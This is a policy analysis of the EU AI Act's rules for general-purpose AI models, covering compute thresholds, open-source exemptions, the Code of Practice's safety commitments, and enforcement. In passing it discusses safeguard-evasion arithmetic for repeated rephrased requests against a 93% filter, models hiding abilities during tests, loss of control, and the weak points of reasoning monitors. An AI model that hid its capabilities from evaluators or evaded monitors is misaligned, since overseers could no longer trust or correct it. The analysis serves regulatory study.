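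The legal problem remains even if ESM3 is harmless. ESM3 does not generate human language, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among their examples of narrow models. Article 55 does not apply to a model that is not general-purpose, however serious the risk. Other parts of the law suggest that biological models could be covered. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, and the Act's preamble lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. The European Commission also accepted in an earlier set of answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that a model built for a number of tasks in one specific domain could be general enough.

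The paper's compute figure for the smallest ESM3 needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues state that even this version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. But the approximation above gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. The stated figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. If it does belong to that version, the small, downloadable one fails the compute requirement as well as the language requirement. Dropping the language requirement would then probably bring in only the largest version, which already has safety filters.

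Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51, or it could revise the guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. Other laws, such as export controls on dual-use goods, could cover biological models. They prefer designation combined with new guidelines, because an amendment would take years. But an amendment would target the risk more directly, since a protein model's danger does not depend on how many other things it can do. None of these remedies would recover the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, so they would do more to control future models than this one.

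Language models can also fall below the threshold through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines do not count the computing power used to train the larger model, so the small one may be much more capable than its counted computing power suggests. This gap is wider when a company distills somebody else's model than when it builds both, because the Commission treats later development from the same large pre-training run as part of one model.

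The Act treats a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, however much compute was used to train it. But the guidelines tie the duty to notify to the compute threshold above which a model is presumed to have those capabilities. The provider of a model below the threshold could therefore have all the duties of Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, and the AI Office would have to find out in some other way.

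Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the focus on advanced capabilities altogether. They worry that measuring models by compute misses small systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catches large models that hardly anyone uses. They see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't show that Article 55 is the remedy. If an ordinary model spreads bias through thousands of hiring tools, better rules for those tools may help more than testing the model for loss of control.

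### Less advanced models above the threshold

The opposite error becomes more common as computing power gets cheaper. Carey reports that about 25 models had crossed the threshold by 2025, all from private companies, and that 63 had reached 10^24 operations by December 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. The number of companies is smaller, since one company may have several models above the threshold.

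The legal case for exempting some of these models from the heavier duties starts with the Act's definitions. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(64) ties those capabilities to the most advanced models. If Article 51 is read with these definitions, a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold in 2026 but performs far below the leading models cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense. On this reading, the threshold is only evidence of what a model can do. The independent experts who chaired the work on the Safety and Security chapter read the Act this way. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

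The guidelines largely support this reading. Under them, the level of capability that counts as high-impact rises over time, and when a provider contests the presumption, the Commission asks whether the model is "amongst the most advanced". Requiring a model to match the very best would make little sense, because only one or two models can do so at a time.

Still, a model does not become less dangerous when its competitors improve. If a model can help somebody make a pathogen in 2026, it will give the same help in 2028, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. The Commission's earlier answers refer to "potential societal adaptation", meaning that society may learn to cope with a given level of capability. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since developers can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older one could exploit. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because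 vaccines and detection may improve much more slowly than models. A provider that shows only that others are ahead may therefore have a good legal argument while giving the AI Office very little information about its own model's risk.

Carey thinks the concept of systemic risk is itself the problem. In finance, the term refers to linked failures that bring down a whole system, and regulators can study real cases such as the 2008 crisis. The AI Act stretches it to cover anything from infrastructure failures to the erosion of democracy, much of which has not happened yet. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with whichever models are most advanced at the time. In Carey's view, the law has turned scientific uncertainty into a permanent legal category, and the threshold doesn't specify which harms it is supposed to prevent. Carey still wants these models to be regulated, but objects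 that sorting them into two groups abandons the principle that duties should grow with risk.

That last objection is overstated. The duties of Article 55 are flexible enough to vary among models in the class, and the guidelines call for measures that are proportionate to the risks. Carey also writes that the threshold assumes smaller models pose no systemic risk, although the Act allows the Commission to designate them as models with systemic risk. The threshold is crude, but it is the most predictable part of the classification, because a company planning a model for 2028 can calculate how many operations its training will take without knowing what "most advanced" will mean by then.

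France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

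Raising the compute threshold before revising the criteria would be a mistake. With a threshold of 10^26, the 200-billion-parameter model in the example would automatically drop out of the class, and its provider would no longer have to notify the Commission. This would save providers work, but the AI Office would lose its early warning about every model between the old and new thresholds without gaining a better way to find the dangerous ones.

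### Measuring capabilities or reach

One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly. Evaluators would run a model on several general benchmarks, such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks, and combine the results into a weighted score. The regulator would choose a reference model whose score would set the threshold. Experts would update the method every six months.

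A benchmark score is closer to the Act's wording than a count of operations, and it would cover a capable distilled model. But a company that needs to know its duties before training would get the score too late. Benchmarks become outdated too, and HumanEval, one of the programming tests in the proposal, no longer separates the best models from good ones. General benchmarks would also miss ESM3, which cannot answer a science question, so the Commission would need to test models like it for specific dangerous abilities.

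Another study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, suggests how the Commission could measure a model's reach. Reach matters most for risks such as bias, where the harm grows with the number of people who use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses reach to place extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is a poor guide to weapons risks, because one competent attacker may be enough. A reach criterion could also bring more providers under the duties, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes. Companies that complain about the compute threshold might therefore object even more to a reach criterion.

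Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most expensive safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that will be used in high-risk areas. Compute would work well as a first filter in such a scheme because the Commission can use it early to decide which models to examine, though it is a poor guide to which of them need the full set of duties. The Act already allows for both stages, since providers notify on the basis of compute and can then contest their classification on the basis of capabilities. The Commission could make the second stage easier by publishing the benchmark results it would accept as a rebuttal. A formal tier with notification but no other duties would be harder to create, because a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of the law.

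### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt from the two documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. The Commission's reasons are that open models support research and innovation, and that publishing them already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to secure.

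The conditions are strict enough that some models their developers advertise as "open" will fail them. According to the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider may sell optional support, but it may not charge for access to the model and generally may not demand personal data in return. It may prohibit particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

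This exemption applies to companies of any size. It rests on the assumption that the public already has the information, which is only partly true. The provider does not have to publish the training process or the test results, which the AI Office could otherwise request. Their absence hardly matters for a weak model, but the Office would need the test results to decide whether to designate a model just below the threshold.

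Open models above the systemic-risk threshold lose the exemption, and their risk justifies holding them to the same duties as closed models. Once a company has released a model's parameters, it cannot take them back and users can remove the safeguards, so mitigation can often work only before release. The Commission acknowledges that open models also help safety research, but it concludes that providers may need to assess and reduce the risks before releasing them.

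### Companies that modify another company's model

Thousands of companies adapt models they did not build. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

For the 200-billion-parameter model in the example, a third of the original training compute is 6 × 10^24 operations, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens. Hardly any customer does this, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify currently. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

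A modifier that crosses this line needs to document only its own changes under Article 53. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55.

The one-third rule is based on how much computing power a modification uses, not on its risk or the size of the company making it. It assumes that the original provider can foresee what smaller modifications will do. This is sensible for ordinary adaptation, since a law firm that trains a model on its own contracts should not have to run tests for biological weapons. But removing a model's safeguards may take only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The original provider can watch for such changes if customers modify the model on its servers, but can only try to anticipate them if it has released the parameters.

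Because the rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. It would be better for the Commission to state this in the guidelines, with examples, than to lower the one-third figure for everyone. The JRC (2025) describes another external study that uses changes in a model's behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Behaviour is a closer indicator of risk, but modifiers would have to test the model before they knew whether they had any duties.

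### Small providers

A provider's size affects its ordinary duties more than its safety duties. Recital 109 of the Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, to comply without excessive cost. Providers of systemic-risk models get narrower relief under Article 56(5), under which reporting commitments in a code of practice should reflect differences in size and capacity. Article 56(2) requires the measures to remain proportionate to the risks. A small company may therefore write shorter reports, but it has to assess the same dangers. The extra relief for small mid-caps in the 2026 amending regulation does not change this.

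The distinction is sound because shorter reports can save a small team a good deal of work without hiding anything important, whereas skipping a test leaves the same gap in knowledge at a start-up as at Google. Few small companies are affected so far. The Commission said in earlier answers that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a provider that reaches it has money, even if it has few employees. That reasoning will weaken as training gets cheaper, and it doesn't apply to companies that the Commission might designate below the threshold.

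For these companies, time and outside help would be more useful than an exemption. The guidelines already provide for "particular consideration" for providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, so that they can release their first one without undue delay. This favours newcomers of any size, including very large ones. The higher threshold that France and Germany argue for has a similar weakness, because it would relieve every company whose models fall between the old threshold and the new one, whether it is a start-up in Paris or a much larger competitor in California.

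## What does the Code of Practice fix, and what does it leave to the company?

Article 55 leaves many questions open for both start-ups and large companies. For companies that sign it, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) answers some of them in its chapter on safety and security. The chapter contains ten commitments in 40 pages. These set firm rules for procedure, such as which documents a company must write and when the AI Office must receive them, but let the company decide how much risk it will accept.

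Where the chapter leaves a choice open, it usually calls for something "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The EU's proportionality test also requires balance, which this definition omits, although the preamble says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The preamble also says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can "conclusively" rule out the risk with simpler ones. The company is the first to judge what is appropriate, but it cannot simply choose the cheapest option.

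| Step | What the chapter fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A written policy, ready at least two weeks before release and reviewed at least once a year | When to run extra tests during development |
| Identifying risks | Four risks that everyone must assess | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators | Which tests to use, and how to express the estimated risk |
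| Accepting risk | Measurable risk tiers, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, what is acceptable and how large the safety margin is |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security mitigations | A minimum set of attackers to defend against, and a list of controls | Whether to replace a listed control with an equivalent |
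| Model report | The contents, and delivery by the day of release | How much detail the risk calls for |
| Incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Whether its model was probably involved |

### The framework and the list of risks

A company starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for managing systemic risk. In it, the company describes its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require and who is responsible for what. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template with example wording and placeholder sections. The template saves drafting time, but a company still has to work out tiers that fit its own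 models.

The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Every signatory must assess four:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
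- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter lists examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democratic processes. But the company only has to analyse the risks it finds to be systemic, and a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so a company could consider discrimination, decide that it does not meet this condition and leave it out of the analysis.

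Earlier drafts gave companies less choice about which risks to assess. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six risks, among them large-scale illegal discrimination and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made automated research part of the risk of losing human oversight but kept discrimination as a separate risk. The final text mentions discrimination only as an example of the risks a company must consider but may not have to assess fully. The lawmakers who complained in March 2025 that assessing such risks had become "entirely voluntary" were therefore also partly right about the final Code.

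The second draft gave criteria for naming a risk, such as whether a model's provider can meaningfully assess it. Discrimination depends heavily on what other companies do with a model, which is a reason to limit what the provider must do about it, but a weaker reason to let the provider decide whether to analyse it at all.

### Evaluation

For each identified risk, the company collects background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

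An appendix sets standards for the quality of testing. Testers must use the model as skilfully as a relevant attacker would, and must reduce the chance that it hides its abilities during a test. They need suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and enough time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is the chapter's closest approach to a standard for how much testing is enough. That period includes designing the tests and analysing the results, so a company can still use automated tests that run quickly.

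The company must run its own tests and, with some exceptions, have independent outside evaluators test the model before release. After release, it must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

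### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

For the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above what the model has reached. In cyber offence, for instance, a company might place a model in tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws, in tier 2 if it can find new flaws with an expert's help, and in tier 3 if it can do so alone. It could accept tier 2 with good monitoring but not tier 3, while a competitor could accept tier 3 too. Both must justify their choices and include a safety margin for faulty tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model, but the chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

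If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If necessary, it must also restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. This is the strictest rule in the chapter, and whether it applies depends entirely on criteria the company writes.

The drafters had considered a common standard. Under the second draft, companies were to put their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. One proposed performance indicator was whether every identified risk had an unacceptable tier. For the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters concentrated on simplifying the text. The final chapter has neither a common scale nor performance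 indicators.

A common scale of tiers that experts don't yet agree on could put the limit in the wrong place, and the first draft had included a question to respondents about whether any standard or consensus was forming. But companies have to define and justify tiers anyway, so letting them use their own scales saves them little paperwork. It mainly gives them freedom over when to release a model, but it also allows two companies to reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

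### Safeguards and security

The chapter gives examples of safety mitigations, none of them compulsory, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users at first. The company's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get round them, taking into account how it releases the model. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, find the Code more prescriptive than comparable international frameworks, but note that it doesn't specify which safety measures to use. A fixed list would be difficult to write because a filter that works on the company's servers is of no use once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

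The rules on security are far more specific. The company must protect its models against insiders, including the models themselves, and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must plan for state-backed hackers only if it expects them. The controls include multi-factor authentication, strong encryption of the stored model and a check at least every six months on who has access. The company can replace most of these controls with others that achieve the same objective.

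### Reports on models and incidents

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. It also includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must update the report when something seriously undermines the reasoning in it, such as an incident or a better test. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

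The chapter also puts numbers on the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

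Each deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The deadlines have an exception for exceptional circumstances. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably fall under the five-day deadline. A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, which makes sense because an attack may still be spreading and the AI Office can do more about it if it hears early.

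Neither of the first two drafts contained these deadlines. Respondents had supported incident reporting but asked for more clarity, according to the drafters' notes in the European Commission's second draft. The first draft required companies to report near misses, and the second only encouraged it. Under the final chapter, companies report them mainly as background to a serious incident, though they may also have to update their model report after a near miss. Dropping the separate duty to report near misses weakened the Code, because the AI Office may now learn of a dangerous fault only after it has hurt somebody.

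### What lowers the burden, and on what conditions

The chapter relaxes some testing requirements. During development, a company can use light evaluations, such as automated tests, that don't have to meet the standards in the appendix, as long as it also carries out a full assessment before release. This requirement is stricter than the tiered method of Mougan and colleagues, in which testing can end if a model clearly fails easy tasks. In the full assessment, the company doesn't need to repeat earlier work on the model that is still appropriate.

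The broadest relief is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another one, called the safe reference model. A company can claim this separately for each risk, if all of the following are true:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
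- It knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The company must also know the reference model well and allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the new model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still do its own assessment and explain in the model report why the comparison is valid.

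A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called this clause "pretty broad ranging". The speaker gave the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, showing that Opus is safe and applying similar safeguards to Sonnet. This seems a good use of the rule. If Opus is the most capable of the three in every relevant respect, testing it thoroughly reveals most of what outside evaluators could learn from testing the others.

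The definition of a reference model is harder to defend. Normally the reference model must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. But a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 also qualifies, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less each year, since few new frontier models will score as low as one from early 2025, but it could still help the provider of a less advanced model avoid outside testing.

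A company can also do without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This condition is sensible because a shortage of evaluators doesn't make a model safer.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

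Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can give less detail in their model reports, but only as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can make one board member responsible for oversight where a larger company would have a committee, and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

### What companies objected to during the drafting

Respondents disagreed about outside evaluation from the beginning. The European Commission's first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but did not define "sufficient". The drafters' notes in the second draft summarise the reactions without naming anyone. Providers said that there were still too few established evaluators for a strict rule, that outside tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could become a system of prior approval. Some respondents wanted outside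 testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it to be compulsory and stricter than the first draft proposed.

The drafters responded by narrowing the rule in the second draft. A company did not need outside assessors for a risk if it had the expertise itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market. If it needed an assessor but found none, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. The drafters also pointed out that the results were due only at release and that companies could disagree with the assessors' recommendations, so nobody would have to approve a model in advance.

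The final text is stricter in most respects. Outside evaluation is now the default for every systemic risk a company identifies. To avoid it, the company must now compare its model with a specific reference model it knows well, rather than with the market in general. The text is looser in one respect, since a company that lacks expertise no longer needs outside help if its model is similarly safe. CCIA Europe still objected to this version. The final text answers the complaint about the shortage of evaluators well, because a company that searches properly and finds none can still release its model.

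The companies largely got what they wanted on the timing of the model report. The first draft required them to send it before they decided to release a model. Companies worried that this, too, implied a need for approval, so the second draft moved the deadline to the release itself and only encouraged them to send the report two weeks earlier. The final text keeps that deadline and allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company can send the test results later.

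A three-week delay in reporting reduces protection only slightly when a model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can still restrict access if the AI Office finds a problem. If people can download the model, the AI Office may not see the evidence until it is too late to stop copies from spreading. The drafters could have required an earlier report for downloadable models and addressed the companies' concern by stating that release did not depend on approval.

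The first draft also required the report to be identical to the one the company used for its own decision. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and could make things worse, since legal departments might demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning and evidence instead. The change was reasonable because the AI Office learns more from a company whose staff are free to write down bad news.

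Providers also objected to publishing the reports, calling it too burdensome and more than the Act requires. The second draft allowed more redaction and let companies publish the model descriptions they usually release anyway. Under the final text, they have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This saves companies work without reducing what the regulator knows, because the AI Office still gets the full report. Outside researchers, however, have less to check.

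### An example: a slightly improved model

Suppose a company releases a model in March after a full assessment. Outside evaluators test it for the four named risks, and the company has identified no others. In September it wants to release a version with extra training in programming. The new version scores the same as the old one on the light benchmarks for weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but its success rate on a cyber benchmark of 500 tasks rises from 38% to 46%.

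If nothing else relevant has changed, the new version is similarly safe for the first three risks. The company can reuse most of its earlier work on them and doesn't need new outside evaluations.

For cyber offence, the company has to decide how to interpret the eight-point improvement. If the two test runs are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points at 95% confidence, so the improvement is probably real. With only 100 tasks, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same improvement could be chance. A company might therefore find it easier to claim that nothing had changed if it used a less precise benchmark. The chapter guards against this by accepting only a negligible margin of error and requiring a safety margin for measurement errors.

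The company may still argue that the improvement is minor and doesn't materially increase the risk. If it concludes that the increase is material, it must reassess the cyber risk with outside evaluators, who would normally need about four weeks. It must also compare the results with its risk tiers and finish the updated model report before the release. It would need outside evaluators for one risk instead of four, with little loss of knowledge about the other three.

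If the company concludes that the increase is not material, the new version counts as similarly safe for all four risks. No outsider has to test it, and the six-monthly update is no longer due. The AI Office might not receive a new report, although it could ask for the company's records. This is acceptable if the model is far below the next cyber tier, but if it is close, an eight-point increase could be enough to make it dangerous, and the company should bring in outside evaluators.

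A series of small improvements is harder to deal with. If each of the next five versions gains two points over the one before, each step may look negligible, although the total gain is ten points. Each version can become the reference for the next once it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, even if no outsider has tested it. The company could avoid this problem by comparing every new version with the last one that outside evaluators tested. It already has the scores, so this would take almost no extra work, but the chapter does not require it.

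## Does this flexibility make the duties harder to enforce?

A company that let ten points of improvement build up in this way could keep every commitment in the Code and still break the AI Act. According to the Code's opening section, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission enforces Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, not the Code. Conversely, a signatory that breaks a commitment has not necessarily broken the law, and the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act or for defying a request or order made under it.

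### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the GPAI Code may "rely on" it to show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The difference may be small for a signatory that keeps its commitments, because the Commission has judged the Code adequate and would have to explain why following it was not enough. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written while the Code was still a draft, overstates the benefit of signing by describing it as a presumption of conformity.

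Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code, and to send other companies more requests for information and more detailed ones. This extra burden on non-signatories is real but defensible, because the AI Office already knows what the Code contains and would have to learn each outsider's approach from scratch.

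Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The Act does not specify whether they raise or lower the fine, though the natural reading is that keeping good commitments lowers it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that signatories might also face additional penalties for breaking their commitments, so a company weighing the risks might decline to sign and hope that regulators start with the companies that promised most.

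This fear is only partly justified under the Act, because breaking a commitment is not in itself an infringement. But a broken commitment can be useful evidence. A company that promised to have outsiders test its model, then skipped the test without a permitted reason, can hardly claim it didn't know such testing was expected.

### Who signed and who refused

Most of the best-known Western developers signed the whole Code. In July 2025, xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and that its copyright rules were an overreach. xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53.

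Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that its measures went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe. The objection that the Code goes beyond the Act, which CCIA Europe also made, has some force, since the Act does not mention safety frameworks or 20 days of testing. The objection about legal uncertainty is harder to follow, because a company that does not sign still has the duties of Article 55, with less guidance on how to meet them.

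The only partial signatory on the Commission's list signed the Code's safety chapter and left out the other two. One would expect the opposite if the safety chapter were the heaviest burden in the Code. Industry may take this as a sign that the safety commitments are workable, and safety groups may reply that companies accept the commitments because they let companies make the important decisions themselves. The signatures alone do not show which explanation is right.

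### Making the Code binding

In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. Whether the Commission still has this option depends on how the July 2026 amendments affected that paragraph. The Act does not define "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On this reading, Meta would have to follow a Code it refused to sign. On a narrower reading, modelled on EU data protection law, approval only gives the code recognition throughout the EU.

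The article finds the broader reading more consistent with the rest of the Act. A serious objection is that Article 55 lets a provider choose other adequate means of compliance, and an implementing act cannot take away a choice that the Act grants. Even if the broader reading prevailed, Meta would have to define risk tiers but could still decide where to set them. General validity would extend the Code to more companies without making its open terms more precise.

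The Commission could also write common rules for all providers, but only if nobody had finished a code by August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, declared the Code adequate that month, so they would have to reverse that assessment first.

A harmonised standard would replace the Code as the usual way to show compliance. It would give more legal certainty mainly to companies, although people often describe it as the point at which the rules will become firm. Standards are voluntary, like the Code, but a provider that followed one would be legally presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption. Enforcement would become easier if the standard set demanding thresholds, but harder than it is today if it merely repeated the Code's open language.

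### A company that meets its own lax threshold

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Critics of the open wording argue that if the law requires "adequate" mitigation and the provider itself defines what is adequate, it can answer any accusation by showing that it met its own criteria.

Suppose a provider's model can find and exploit new software flaws on its own. The provider decides the risk is acceptable if a filter blocks at least 90% of harmful requests in testing. The filter blocks 93%, and the provider releases the model. But an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about an 89% chance in 30.

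The provider's defence is weaker than it looks, even though it has a measurable criterion, a margin of three points and a test result to match, and no rule requires a higher figure. Its criteria are evidence of how it reasoned, but the duty to mitigate comes from Article 55. If the provider has signed the Code, it is also called on to have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get round them, and a threshold that ignores second attempts does not seriously address that requirement.

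Negligence might not be hard to prove either. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a fine requires only that the company could not have been unaware of the anti-competitive nature of its conduct. The company did not have to know that it was breaking the law, and mistaken legal advice was no excuse. Nobody has tested this approach under the AI Act, but if courts adopt it, the provider would struggle to deny negligence, because security teams know that attackers try more than once.

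The critics' argument is stronger where experts disagree. If the filter blocked 99.5% of requests, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 5% chance of getting through at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker could do with the model and what other safeguards are in place. The Commission might think the provider had struck the wrong balance but would find it hard to show negligence. It could still order further mitigation without proving fault, but only after an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Open wording therefore protects debatable choices much more than careless ones, and it makes the Commission's evaluations more important.

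If the law required filters to block 99% of requests on a named test, the provider with 93% would clearly be in breach, and the AI Office could establish this without any dispute among experts. But the provider could also train its filter on that test until it reached 99%, while attackers using newer methods got through far more often. The Commission would then struggle to punish the provider, because it would have complied with the law.

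The usual case against fixed rules is that they age quickly and reward box-ticking, and events in 2026 lend it some support. In 2025, a legislator might reasonably have required companies to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, since many researchers regarded this as a promising way to catch misbehaviour. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, argues that such monitoring offers little practical protection. Somebody who reads a single record of a model's reasoning may spot the problem, but a company has to detect it among millions of records. A provider could have complied with the monitoring rule and still missed the attack.

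The open wording may reflect lobbying as well as the pace of technology. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that large technology companies had heavily influenced the weakening of the Code. US companies made up nearly half of the organisations at special workshops for model providers, while some 350 other organisations had more limited access. Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. Access does not prove influence over any particular clause. Outside evaluation also became stricter during the drafting, although the common scale of risk tiers disappeared.

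A minimum figure would catch the provider with the 93% filter. The open duty would still apply to the provider that trained its filter on the test, as long as the law made clear that meeting the minimum was not enough. However, it is hard to set a minimum that will still be meaningful two years later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

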